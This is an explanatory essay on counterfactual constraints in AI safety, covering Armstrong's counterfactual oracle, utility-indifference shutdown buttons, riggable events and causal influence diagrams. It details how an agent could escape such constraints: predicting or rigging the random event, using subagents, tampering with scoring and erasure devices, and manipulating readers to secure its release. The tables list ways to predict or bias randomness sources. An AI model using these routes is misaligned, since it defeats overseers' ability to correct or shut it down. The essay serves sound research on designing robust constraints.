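# How agents escape counterfactual constraints: successors, random events and the devices that carry out the query

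## What a counterfactual constraint is and what counts as escaping it

A counterfactual constraint is a rule for judging an artificial agent by what happens in one specified branch of events, whether or not that branch occurs. Researchers in AI safety have proposed such rules since 2010, mainly for systems that might become more capable than the people in charge of them. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote many of these proposals. One proposal gives a question-answering system its reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so that the system has nothing to gain from manipulating readers. These rules are appealing because a designer can apply them without understanding all of the agent's goals, but an agent can sometimes follow the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose.

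In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines a policy as a map from the agent's history, meaning its past observations and actions, to probabilities over its next action. A reward is a number that scores a history. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) defines a utility function as one that scores whole possible worlds. Most of the proposals assume an agent that maximises expected utility or reward. Such an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability under a given policy, adds up the results, and follows the policy with the largest total.

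A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Everyday counterfactuals are vague. "Had the bus come late, she would have missed her train" doesn't specify why the bus came late, and a snowstorm that delayed the bus might also have delayed the train. Designers of constraints reduce some of this vagueness by having the outcome of a random event, X, decide which branch occurs. If X is a coin toss, "what would have happened had it landed heads" has a fairly clear meaning, because the coin could have landed heads without anything earlier having been different.

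Armstrong and O'Rourke show why someone might judge an agent in such a roundabout way with the example of a robot at a concert hall. At the door it hands out wristbands marked "18 and over", and later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point for asking a guest for identification, and another if a human check, which happens one time in a hundred, shows that it misjudged a guest. In their figures, a guest who looks under age is under age with probability 2/3. Giving this guest a wristband risks a one-point penalty with probability 2/3 × 1/100, or about 0.007, and almost guarantees the point for a drink, so its expected value is about 0.99. Turning the guest away is worth nothing, so the robot gives everybody a wristband.

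The designers wanted the reward to depend on the wristband without giving the robot a motive to influence who wears one. One repair Armstrong and O'Rourke offer is a counterfactual constraint, which rewards the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identification. The robot hardly ever checks anyone, so its reward depends on a situation that almost never occurs.

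### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. A capable enough oracle might still find an answer that persuades its readers to let it out. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible output leads to the oracle's release, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Operators could remove this incentive by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its output, but then a true answer would earn no more reward than a false one, and the oracle would be useless.

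The counterfactual oracle is their way out. Operators ask about some measurable quantity F, say a company's share price in three months, and the oracle outputs a number o. A random device then picks the branch. With a small probability it picks erasure, written E. In that case nobody ever sees o, and an automatic system records it, waits until a source chosen in advance gives the value of F, and scores the answer. In every other case the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read o. The reward is

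R' = I_E R

where R is the score and I_E, the indicator of erasure, equals 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it does not.

Suppose erasure has a probability of 1 in 100, an honest forecast would score 0.9 on average, and a text that persuades its readers to release the oracle would score 0.1 as a forecast. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so nothing readers do can earn it a reward. The honest forecast therefore has an expected reward of 0.009, and the manipulative text 0.001. A smaller chance of erasure shrinks both numbers but doesn't change their ratio, so operators can, in theory, read nearly all the answers and still preserve the incentive to forecast honestly.

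The design works only if the zero reward is final. In a forum thread about it, *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that an oracle could beat it by answering every question with the same dangerous message K, since someone would eventually read K however often the answers were erased. The reply was that each question is a separate episode, which ends before anyone reads K, and the oracle gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards. An oracle that cared about its rewards over many questions would be more worrying.

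The score R also has to favour the truth, and for this Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule. This is a function S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals E(F), the expected value of F. (The letter E does double duty here. In front of a bracket it stands for expectation, and elsewhere for erasure.) The usual example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the answer 15 has an expected score of −25 and the answer 10 has an expected score of −50, so the oracle does best by giving the mean. More generally, any strictly convex, differentiable function g yields a proper scoring rule:

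S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g'(o)

The expected score is g(o) + (E(F) − o) g'(o), which is the height at E(F) of the tangent line to g at o. A convex curve lies above its tangent lines, so the expected score is at most g(E(F)), and it equals g(E(F)) only when o = E(F).

Multiplying the scoring rule by the indicator gives the reward I_E S(F, o). This is zero without erasure, so the oracle's best answer is E(F|E), the expected value of F given that erasure occurs. When erasure occurs, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F and E(F|E, o) is the same for every o. This removes the circularity found in ordinary forecasts, where predicting that a share will rise may lead investors to buy it and so make the prediction true.

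The constraint also means that the answers describe a world in which nobody saw them, which may differ from the world in which somebody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the question "will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *An Oracle standard trick* added that the more people rely on an oracle, the stranger the world without its answer becomes, because that world has just lost its best source of predictions. Business decisions made without the oracle would be poor guides to business decisions made with it.

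That post describes the idea in terms of behaviour. The oracle acts as if it believed nobody would read its message, but it holds no false belief. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on indifference draws a parallel with a bet on a coin. Someone who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone with accurate beliefs whose reward is fixed if the coin lands heads, because the bet matters only if it lands tails. One reader of the forum post thought it a bad idea to separate what a system believes from what it does, and expected this to make its behaviour fragile. Armstrong answered that the oddity is in the utility function, not the decision procedure, and that a system which rewrites itself is much more likely to preserve its values than a quirk in its reasoning. This is a fair answer for an agent that maximises a utility function somebody wrote down, but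 it is less reassuring for a system whose goals came from training and which nobody can read off.

### The button that works only if X = 1

The other design used throughout the literature is utility indifference, Armstrong's name for adjusting an agent's utility so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a given event. It started from his 2010 scenario in which a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. This protects nobody if the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to spend effort on the explosives, and a plan to defect would be simpler, and more likely to succeed by its own standards, if it left them alone.

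Later versions use a change of goals instead of explosives. The agent begins with a utility function u, and its operators have a button that replaces u with another function, v, which might reward it for shutting down. An agent that maximises u has a reason to stop anyone pressing the button, since an agent that maximises v will do little to increase u. In Armstrong's version, set out in *Indifference utility functions*, the change happens only if somebody presses the button and a random event also has the outcome X = 1, which it nearly always does. The agent also receives compensation, calculated in advance, so that it expects the same utility whether a press succeeds or fails. If it would expect 10 units from u after a failed press and 4 units from v after a successful one, it gets 6 extra units when the press succeeds.

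A commenter on another forum post, *Double indifference is better indifference*, gives the plainest account of this. Pressing the button triggers the toss of a coin that lands heads once in a billion times. The agent's values change if the coin lands tails, but the agent chooses its policy on the assumption that it will land heads. It therefore plans as if the button does nothing, and has no reason to guard it or press it.

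The agent plans for a peculiar world, though, in which people press the button and nothing happens. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) observed that people in this situation will try again, try to shut the machine down, or panic. He would have preferred an agent indifferent between people choosing u and people choosing v, but the button design only makes the agent indifferent between a change that works and a change that fails.

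The shutdown button is part of a wider problem called corrigibility, which is how to design a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues analyzed shutdown buttons in work published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and concluded that no proposal had yet met all the requirements one would intuitively want. Nayebi (2026) returned to their five requirements at a workshop on machine ethics. The first is that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button.

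### Armstrong's recipe and Soares's objection

The oracle and the button share a method that Armstrong (2015) set out in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*. The designer first finds a stochastic event that the AI cannot manipulate. Armstrong suggests a chaotic process, the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process, or possibly something connected with the AI's own decisions, provided the AI has no access to it. The designer then makes whatever matters depend on that event, such as whether a device erases an oracle's answer or whether an AI's utility changes. The counterfactual is the event's other outcome. If X = 1 means that the utility changes, the counterfactual is X = 0, and the designer can make X = 1 almost certain as long as X = 0 stays possible.

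Armstrong thought this was the cleanest way to define a counterfactual and asked others to point out problems. Soares replied that the method seemed to amount to causal decision theory, the view that an agent should rate an action only by what the action causes. His example was Newcomb's problem. Before the player chooses, a highly reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the player will also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and players who reason this way nearly always leave with a thousand dollars. Let X = 1 when the predictor is right, and X = 0 when the player may act differently from the prediction. An agent that decides as if X = 0 treats its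 choice as unconnected to the prediction, so it also takes both boxes.

Armstrong did not at first see the connection, so Soares explained it with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own copy. To choose, the agent has to work out what the world would look like if it defected, and someone has to decide whether the copy also defects in that imagined world. Soares meant this kind of question by "counterfactuals". Armstrong replied that he had never intended the method for an agent's own decisions, only for events in the world, possibly past ones, that could have turned out differently. For the button, the aim was to replace the mere fact that it was pressed with something harder to hack.

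The reply answers the objection for the oracle and the button as Armstrong described them, because X in both is a physical event outside the agent's deliberation. The objection still applies to anyone who builds the agent's reasoning about its own choices on the same device. *A shutdown problem proposal*, which presents a later design for a shutdown button, accepts this. It says the design probably has the usual failures of causal decision theory in problems like Newcomb's, and would need a further repair to deal with simulated copies of the button.

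### What counts as an escape

An agent escapes a counterfactual constraint when its conduct satisfies the constraint's definition but the constraint still fails to achieve its purpose. By definition, the oracle's reward equals the score if erasure occurs and zero if it does not. The purpose is to keep the oracle from manipulating the people who read its answers. The button's definition makes the agent's utility depend on a press and on X, and its purpose is to leave people in charge of when the agent's goals change.

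This makes escape a special case of what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the right answers but learns nothing. On their account, the fault in such cases lies in the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and a stronger algorithm is more likely to find the unintended solution. An agent can do this without any wish to deceive. The robot with the wristbands followed the policy with the highest expected reward and had no aims concerning the licensing laws.

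An agent violates the constraint openly, rather than escaping it, if someone presses the button, X comes out as 1 and the agent goes on pursuing u. Anyone who compares its conduct with the rule can see the violation. An oracle that forecasts 15 when F turns out to be 40 has made an error, not an escape, and gets a low score. An accurate estimate of E(F|E) that proves wrong in the world where people read it is not an escape either, because the oracle has answered the question it was asked. Escapes are hard to detect because the agent follows the rule as written and may still get an excellent score.

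What counts as an escape depends largely on how the designer words the rule. If the oracle's reward depends on whether an erasure has really occurred, the oracle gains nothing by making a faulty sensor report one. But if the reward depends on what the sensor reports, as it must in any physical machine, the same trick fully satisfies the definition.

An agent's escape routes are easiest to see in an ordinary case. A road authority weighs a haulage firm's lorries on randomly chosen days and fines the firm for any that are overloaded. The authority judges the firm by its loads on weighing days, but the rule is meant to keep overloaded lorries off the road every day.

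The firm could hand its heavy loads to a subcontractor whose lorries the authority never weighs. Likewise, an AI agent can build or recruit a subagent, any system that pursues a goal on its behalf, to do what the constraint discourages the agent itself from doing. This is why Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists, among the aims of a shutdown design, that the shutdown behaviour should carry over to any subagents or successors the agent builds.

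If the firm learns the dates in advance, it can send out half-empty lorries on those days, and if it has a friend in the authority's office, it can influence which dates come up. Similarly, an agent that can predict the random event can behave well only in the branch where its behaviour counts. If the agent can change the event's probability, the event is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call riggable. Their definition of a compound reward, which switches with events, requires an unriggable event.

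The firm could also tamper with the scales. Every constraint of this kind relies on devices that read the random event, that erase an answer or switch a utility, and that score the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their safety claim for their oracle to cases where nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring system. In the forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a participant asked how to build a scoring system and a containment that stay secure against a superintelligence. The reply was that a contest then under way was partly meant to find out.

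## Writing the constraint down and listing what it assumes

A designer who wants to look for such escapes before building anything has to write down what the agent can see and do, which event selects the branch, and how the reward depends on that event. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this in a world model, μ. It lists the possible states of the world, the agent's possible actions and observations, and the probability of each new state and observation after each action. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and a full history records everything the agent observed and did in one episode.

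### Events an agent can and cannot rig

A world model represents an event X with an indicator variable, I_X, which is a function that assigns a number to each full history: 1 if X happened, 0 if it did not, and a number in between if the history doesn't determine whether X happened. For example, if a fair coin is flipped and the agent never learns anything about how it landed, the indicator of heads is 1/2 on every full history.

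Partway through an episode, I_X has only an expected value, which depends on what has happened so far and on what the agent will do next. Let I_X^π(h) be the expected value of I_X after a history h when the agent follows policy π. This is simply the probability of X at that point. The event is unriggable if

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. It is riggable if any two policies give different values. Since all policies have to agree, an auditor can compare each of them with a single baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses doing nothing as the baseline in a similar condition.

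The agent may still learn about an unriggable event. Suppose the robot at the concert hall thinks a guest is an adult with probability 2/3. If it checks the guest's identification, this probability will rise to 1 with probability 2/3 and fall to 0 with probability 1/3, so on average it stays at 2/3. Checking tells the robot the guest's age without changing it. The robot has far more influence over who wears a wristband. If it gives one to a guest who looks under age, the guest keeps it with probability 298/300, because a human takes it back only if the guest is under age (probability 2/3) and is randomly checked (probability 1/100). If the robot refuses, the guest gets a wristband with probability only 1/300.

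Designers care about this difference when they want a reward to switch with an event. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compound reward does so by weighting each reward by the indicator of its event. With two outcomes it is

R = I_X R₁ + (1 − I_X) R₀

Let p be the probability of X, and suppose the agent expects V₁ from R₁ if X happens and V₀ from R₀ if it doesn't. The expected compound reward is then pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀. If X is unriggable, the agent cannot change p and can only try to raise V₁ and V₀. If X is riggable, the agent can also gain by making the outcome with the higher expected reward more likely. This is why the definition of a compound reward requires unriggable events.

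An agent may even accept a loss on every candidate reward to rig the event. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10 points by the banker's reward, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1 point by the doctor's reward. Asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would have given it 10 instead of 9 by the banker's reward, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. The paper proves that an agent never makes such a sacrifice if its way of settling its reward is unriggable, and that for any riggable way, the rewards can be relabelled so that the agent does.

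### Two repairs for the wristband robot

The robot's points at the bar are a compound reward that depends on a riggable event. In the full version of the example, half the guests are adults, and two thirds of each group look their age. The human checkers also correct any wrong wristband they find, and the robot loses a point at the bar for serving a guest without a wristband.

Either half of this reward would work by itself. With only the points at the door, the robot would do best to give wristbands to the guests who look like adults. With only the points at the bar, it would do best to serve the guests who have wristbands. The trouble comes from adding the two. If the robot assesses guests honestly, half of them end up with wristbands and buy a drink, and it makes a mistake that a human catches with probability 1/3 × 1/100. Its expected reward per guest is

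1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50

If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches an under-age guest with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200, which costs the robot a point, and it sells a drink to everyone else:

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

Cheating pays about twice as well as honesty.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first repair, the counterfactual constraint introduced earlier, is a policy counterfactual. It replaces the riggable event with an unriggable one built from it. The new event, Y, is that the guest *would* have a wristband under a default policy π₀, here always checking identification. In general,

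I_Y(h) = Σ_s μ(s | h) × I_X(π₀, s)

The sum runs over the states s in which the episode may have started. The first factor is the probability of s given the history so far, and the second is the probability that X would have happened if the agent had started in s and followed π₀. (The paper prints π instead of π₀ in the expanded formula, which must be a typo, since the event would then depend on the wrong policy.) Nothing the agent does later can change how the episode started or what the default policy would have led to, so Y is unriggable.

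If the robot always checked identification, every adult would get a wristband and nobody else would, so I_Y is the probability that the guest is an adult. The robot now gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, whether or not the guest has a wristband. With the same probabilities as before, honest assessment earns 1/6 of a point per guest. Giving wristbands and drinks to everybody earns 0, because the points lost on minors cancel the points gained on adults. Following the default policy would give an expected reward of −1 under the original scheme, but the robot never has to follow it.

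Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the same repair with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by writing one, because its message contains no information about what the reward would have been.

This repair needs a suitable default policy and a correct world model. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model, and add that if its estimate differs, the designers must use the agent's estimate in the calculation. To see why, suppose the designers' formula treats a valid-looking card as proof of age, but the robot knows that half of the under-age guests carry good forgeries. A guest who looks under age is an adult with probability 1/3, and will produce a valid-looking card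 with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. In the robot's model, asking for the card therefore doubles the expected value of the designers' I_Y, so the event is riggable even though it was unriggable in the designers' model. The one-point penalty for asking would deter the robot here, but a small enough penalty would not.

The policy counterfactual also stops the reward from depending on the actual wristband, so if a manager removes wristbands from guests who have had enough to drink, the robot will keep serving them. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second repair, the causal counterfactual, for cases where people want the real event to control the agent.

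It uses two auxiliary events that the agent cannot rig. In the example, a human has checked the guest in both events, and the guest is an adult in the first and under age in the second. Serving a drink earns a point in the first case, loses a point in the second, and scores zero if no human checked. Because the checkers correct mistakes, a checked adult always has a wristband and a checked minor never does. At the bar, serving someone with a wristband can therefore only gain points and serving someone without one can only lose them, so the robot serves only guests who have one. At the door, handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase the number of checked adults. Assessing guests honestly is now worth 1/600 of a point per guest, and giving everyone a wristband is worth 0.

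The formal definition requires the auxiliary events to be unriggable and to meet three further conditions. Each must be at most as probable as its real counterpart (wristband or no wristband) would be under the policy that makes that counterpart least likely. Each must be statistically independent of the reward attached to it. At least one must remain possible after every history, so the robot in the example can never be sure that no human has checked. If it could see that the checkers had gone home, drinks would be worth nothing to it and it would have no reason to look at anyone's wrist. The same checks would support effective disbelief, in which an agent acts as if some event could never happen.

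### Drawing the constraint

A causal influence diagram makes it easier to see how the parts of a design affect one another, which formulas can hide. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it maximises, and the remaining nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

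Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a rule for diagrams with one decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility through its influence on that variable. It can have this incentive if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through the variable to a utility node. When such a path exists, some choice of probabilities and rewards creates the incentive, although the actual ones may not, and when there is no path, no choice does. The rule also covers an agent that acts many times, if the diagram treats its choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

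One example is a system that chooses posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing opinions. Designers can remove this path from posts through opinions to reward if they instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The arrow from posts to opinions stays, because people still read the posts. The rule concerns only what the system stands to gain, so the system may still change opinions as a side effect.

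*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to the counterfactual oracle. An ordinary question-answering system has a path from its answer through the state of the world to its reward, so it can earn reward by making a prediction that causes itself to come true. The counterfactual oracle needs two diagrams. In the branch where people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into the reward. In the branch where the answer is erased, the state of the world still affects the reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it.

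A twin network shows the actual and the counterfactual world in one diagram. The two worlds share the same background facts and differ in whatever follows from the change being considered. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network in which the oracle's answer affects the actual world, but the oracle's reward depends on the world where nobody reads the answer, so no path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward. The diagram is a good picture of what the designers want, but it is less useful for finding escapes because it leaves out the random event that selects the branch and the machinery that erases and scores answers.

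The counterfactual world also has to be possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictive AI for probabilities on the assumption that its output does not influence reality. It warns that if this assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could count as valid. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids this problem because the device actually erases some answers.

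*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to the whole counterfactual approach because someone who has read an answer is not in a world where nobody read it. It proposes asking instead for a forecast p that remains correct once people know it, but several values of p may qualify. For example, if depositors withdraw their money after a forecast that their bank will fail and leave it there after a reassuring one, either forecast can prove correct, and an oracle that picks one decides whether the bank fails. The objection concerns how useful a counterfactual answer is, and doesn't show that the oracle regains an incentive to manipulate its readers.

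### Auditing the diagram

An auditor can start by writing the reward as a formula that names every event, then draw the diagram once for each outcome of the random event. The random event needs its own node, and so does each device that reads it, erases an answer, switches a utility or records a score. Combining nodes can hide an escape. If one node stands for the whole state of the world, including the machine that computes the reward, a path that changes the machine looks the same as a path that does the job. Everitt and colleagues separate that machine from the rest of the world when they model an agent that can modify its own reward function.

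Other agents also need nodes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams assign decision and utility nodes to different agents. An auditor can assign such nodes to any subagent that the main agent can build or recruit, even if the main agent has no reason to do so yet.

The next step is to trace every path that starts from the agent's actions and every path from the random event back to the agent's observations. Four kinds of path let the agent escape, and the constraint assumes that none of them exists.

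| Path to look for | Assumption | Escape if the path exists |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's acts to the random event, or to what goes with each outcome | Independence | The agent makes the better-paid branch more likely, or changes what a branch is worth |
| From the random event, or anything that predicts it, to the agent's observations | Secrecy | The agent behaves well only in the branch that counts |
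| From the agent's acts to other agents, and from them to the world | Coverage | A subagent does what the constraint discourages the agent from doing |
| From the agent's acts to the devices | Integrity | A device reports or does something other than what the rule supposes |

The four assumptions come from the argument for the oracle's safety. If the oracle follows policy π, its expected reward is

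P(E | π) × (expected score given E and π)

The designers want the oracle to choose its policy based on the second factor alone. That requires P(E | π) to be the same for every policy, which is the unriggable condition and the first half of independence. In the earlier example, an honest forecast was worth 0.009. If the oracle could write a poor answer that scored only 0.1 but raised the chance of erasure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, that answer would be worth 0.05.

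The sign of the score determines whether the oracle would gain by causing erasures or by preventing them. Under the negative squared error, an erased answer scores at most zero, while an answer that people read always scores zero, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

Independence requires more than a fixed probability, because an agent can exploit an event without changing how likely it is. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose side is decided by a coin toss. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore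 define a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot affect.

Secrecy is needed because the formula doesn't cover answers that people read. Those answers are honest only because the oracle has to choose its answer before it knows whether the device will erase it. If it knew, it could forecast honestly when the answer was about to be erased and write anything when it wasn't. It would gain nothing from knowing, since the honest forecast is worth 0.009 either way. Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* also gives a graphical test for whether an agent could benefit from observing a variable. The test flags erasure because erasure directly affects the reward, but an auditor who then calculates the benefit using the oracle's actual reward gets zero. An auditor who stopped there would miss the leak, because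 an oracle with no reason to seek out the information would also have no reason to be honest in the answers people read if it happened to have it.

The step from "nobody reads the answer" to "the oracle cannot affect the outcome" depends on coverage, because it holds only if the answer is the oracle's sole means of acting. Take the earlier quantity F, which is equally likely to be 10 or 20. The oracle's best answer is 15, with an expected score of −25. If a subagent that the oracle set up earlier can force F to be 10, the oracle can answer 10 and score 0. The answer is accurate and nobody has read it, so the oracle has followed the rule. Yet it has influenced the world to improve its score, which is what its designers were trying to prevent.

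Integrity is the assumption that the symbols in the formula match what the machine records. If a persuasive answer could get a reader to enter a score of 1 in the 99 cases out of 100 where people read it, its expected score would be 0.99. This is a form of reward tampering, or interfering with the process that produces the reward. An agent that interferes with the coin hardware breaks independence if it changes how the coin lands, and integrity if it makes the machine misread the coin.

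### What a proof of unriggability covers

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the policy counterfactual is unriggable by noting that the agent's own policy doesn't appear in the quantities that define I_Y, so it cannot change their value. The proof is correct, but it is about a function inside μ and doesn't show that μ accurately describes the building, the coin and the robot. If a designer draws no arrow from the agent to the coin, the coin in the model is unriggable by construction, even if the agent could easily reach the real one.

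Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding Agent Incentives* that a diagram often only approximates reality. They mention a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. In a natural model of the game, the buttons move a character and no policy can alter the program. A proof of this could be correct for the model and still not apply to the actual game.

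A model may also fail to distinguish two different events. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that events with the same indicator are indistinguishable within μ. In their example, "the robot hands over a drink" and "the guest gets a drink" have the same indicator because guests have no other way to get one. By the same reasoning, if a model has no way for a sensor to fail, "the device erased the answer" and "the sensor reported an erasure" are a single event. Any proof about one is then a proof about the other, even though an agent would exploit the difference between them.

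*Agent Incentives* describes further limits of diagrams. The designer must already know the causal relationships, and diagrams can't easily represent relationships that change over time. The second limit makes coverage harder, because an agent that builds a subagent adds nodes and arrows that weren't there when the auditor drew the diagram.

More recent results also depend on assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a certain kind of agent leaves the *predicted* probability of a successful shutdown unchanged, which helps only as far as the prediction is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer about an AI's decisions, assuming that a well-specified causal model represents the AI's own model of the world. Designers who need to calculate with the agent's model would have to know what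 it is, and for a trained system, finding that out may be harder than writing the constraint.

Records of past episodes can fill only part of the gap. If a device has erased 100 of an oracle's last 10,000 answers, that is good evidence that the oracle's conduct so far has left the erasure rate at about 1 in 100. But the unriggable condition covers every policy the oracle could follow, including ones it has had no reason to try yet.

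## Choosing the random event and keeping the agent away from it

A proof of unriggability takes the random event as given, but a designer has to choose a source for it, and that source must provide both independence and secrecy. Besides Armstrong's chaotic process and sealed record, the candidates include a quantum measurement, the software random number generator that most engineers would probably use, and a fact that takes a lot of computation to find.

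| Source | How an agent might predict it | How it might bias or replace it | What would guard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic process, such as turbulent air | Measure the starting conditions and simulate the rest | Disturb the process in a way it has calculated, or swap the reading | Distance, and a long gap between the agent's last observation and the draw |
| Sealed record of a past process | Find a copy, a person who knows, or another trace of the process | Swap the record, since it cannot change the past | Few copies, and a published fingerprint that exposes a swap |
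| Quantum measurement | Read the result, if the device measures before the agent acts | Interfere with the detector or its wiring | A shielded instrument that measures only after the agent has acted |
| Software generator | Learn the program and its seed | Time its answer to catch a favourable draw, or overwrite the output | A cryptographic generator on a separate machine, with a seed from hardware |
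| Fact that is costly to compute | Do the computation | Swap the stored number | A computation that costs more than the agent could gain |

### Drawing before or after the agent acts

If the random event is a sealed record or a fact that is hard to find out, its outcome is settled before the agent starts work. The agent can't change it, but it can leak. If a device makes its measurement only after the agent has answered, there is no outcome to leak, but the agent has had time to gain access to the device.

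A designer can combine the two by taking one number from 0 to 99 from a sealed record and another from a fresh measurement, then erasing the answer if they add up to 0 or 100. An agent that controls the measurement but doesn't know the sealed number still faces a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, because exactly one sealed number brings the sum to 0 or 100. An agent that has read the sealed number but can neither control nor predict the measurement faces the same chance. The agent therefore has to defeat both sources to gain anything. However, this design requires another machine to add the numbers, and the agent may be able to tamper with that too.

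Chaos keeps a draw unpredictable only for a limited time. Small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic process. If they double every second, an agent whose instruments are a thousand times better than anyone expected can predict about ten seconds further ahead. Because the process is so sensitive, almost anything the agent does, even warming the room slightly, may also change the outcome. This is harmless as long as the agent can't calculate how its actions will change the outcome, because the probability stays the same.

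In his 2010 report, Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant. A coin's probability of 1/2 mostly reflects ignorance of how someone threw it, and an agent that watches the throw closely enough can revise it towards 0 or 1. His other reason was that a quantum measurement keeps the agent from dividing by zero when it calculates utility indifference. The adjusted utility adds U₀ − U₁ to every world in which X = 1, where U₀ and U₁ are the agent's expected utilities if X = 0 and if X = 1, given everything that has happened so far. To calculate U₀, the agent adds up the utility of all the worlds with X = 0, weighted by probability, and divides by their total probability. If it has already worked out that X will be 1, this is zero divided by zero, and what happens next depends on the agent's code. According to standard physics, no earlier fact can reveal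 the result of a suitable quantum measurement, so the agent can't work out X beforehand. Armstrong's fallback was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

A software generator offers less protection. It computes every output from a starting number, the seed, so an agent that knows the program and the seed can work out all the future draws. If the seed comes from the clock, an agent that chooses when to answer can also choose its draw. In the blog post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that he would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographic generator to decide which cases go into a training set. He adds that the secure version is still worth considering for extreme cases, because it takes fairly few resources. His view seems right for a learner that has no access to the generator, but an agent that can run its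 own code on the same machine is much closer to the extreme case.

*A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*, a forum post, describes an off-switch that depends on a fact the agent would need to compute. A program picks a random number x between 0 and 10¹⁰⁰, stores y = f(x) and erases x. The off-switch fails only if x = 0. Recovering x from y would take a powerful computer about 0.1 seconds. The agent can gain very little utility unless x = 0, so if computing x would lower its utility at all, it does better to assume that x = 0 than to find out.

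Armstrong liked the use of a logical fact but doubted that the resources a calculation takes were enough to control whether an agent does it. If the agent can change its utility only by a tiny amount, the resources it uses on the calculation make little difference. An agent with spare computing power gives up nothing by doing the calculation, so the proposal's author suggested using up that power by rewarding the agent for finding more and more prime numbers. The agent can also test whether x is 0 without recovering x, by computing f(0) and comparing the result with y, so f has to be hard to compute as well as hard to invert. The fingerprint of a sealed record has the same weakness. If the record holds one of only a hundred numbers, the agent can fingerprint all hundred and compare, unless the designer mixes in a long random string first. The proposal's author has since written that the post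 no longer deserves attention. The proposal also doesn't provide a new source of randomness, because x starts out as an ordinary random number and the computation only hides it.

Some designs use no actual device and only describe one to a predictive model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking such a model to predict a world in which the result of a random draw kept people from seeing the model's output. This works only if one believes the draw is truly random, and observations alone cannot guarantee that, since the same record of a lottery draw could come from a fair lottery or a rigged one.

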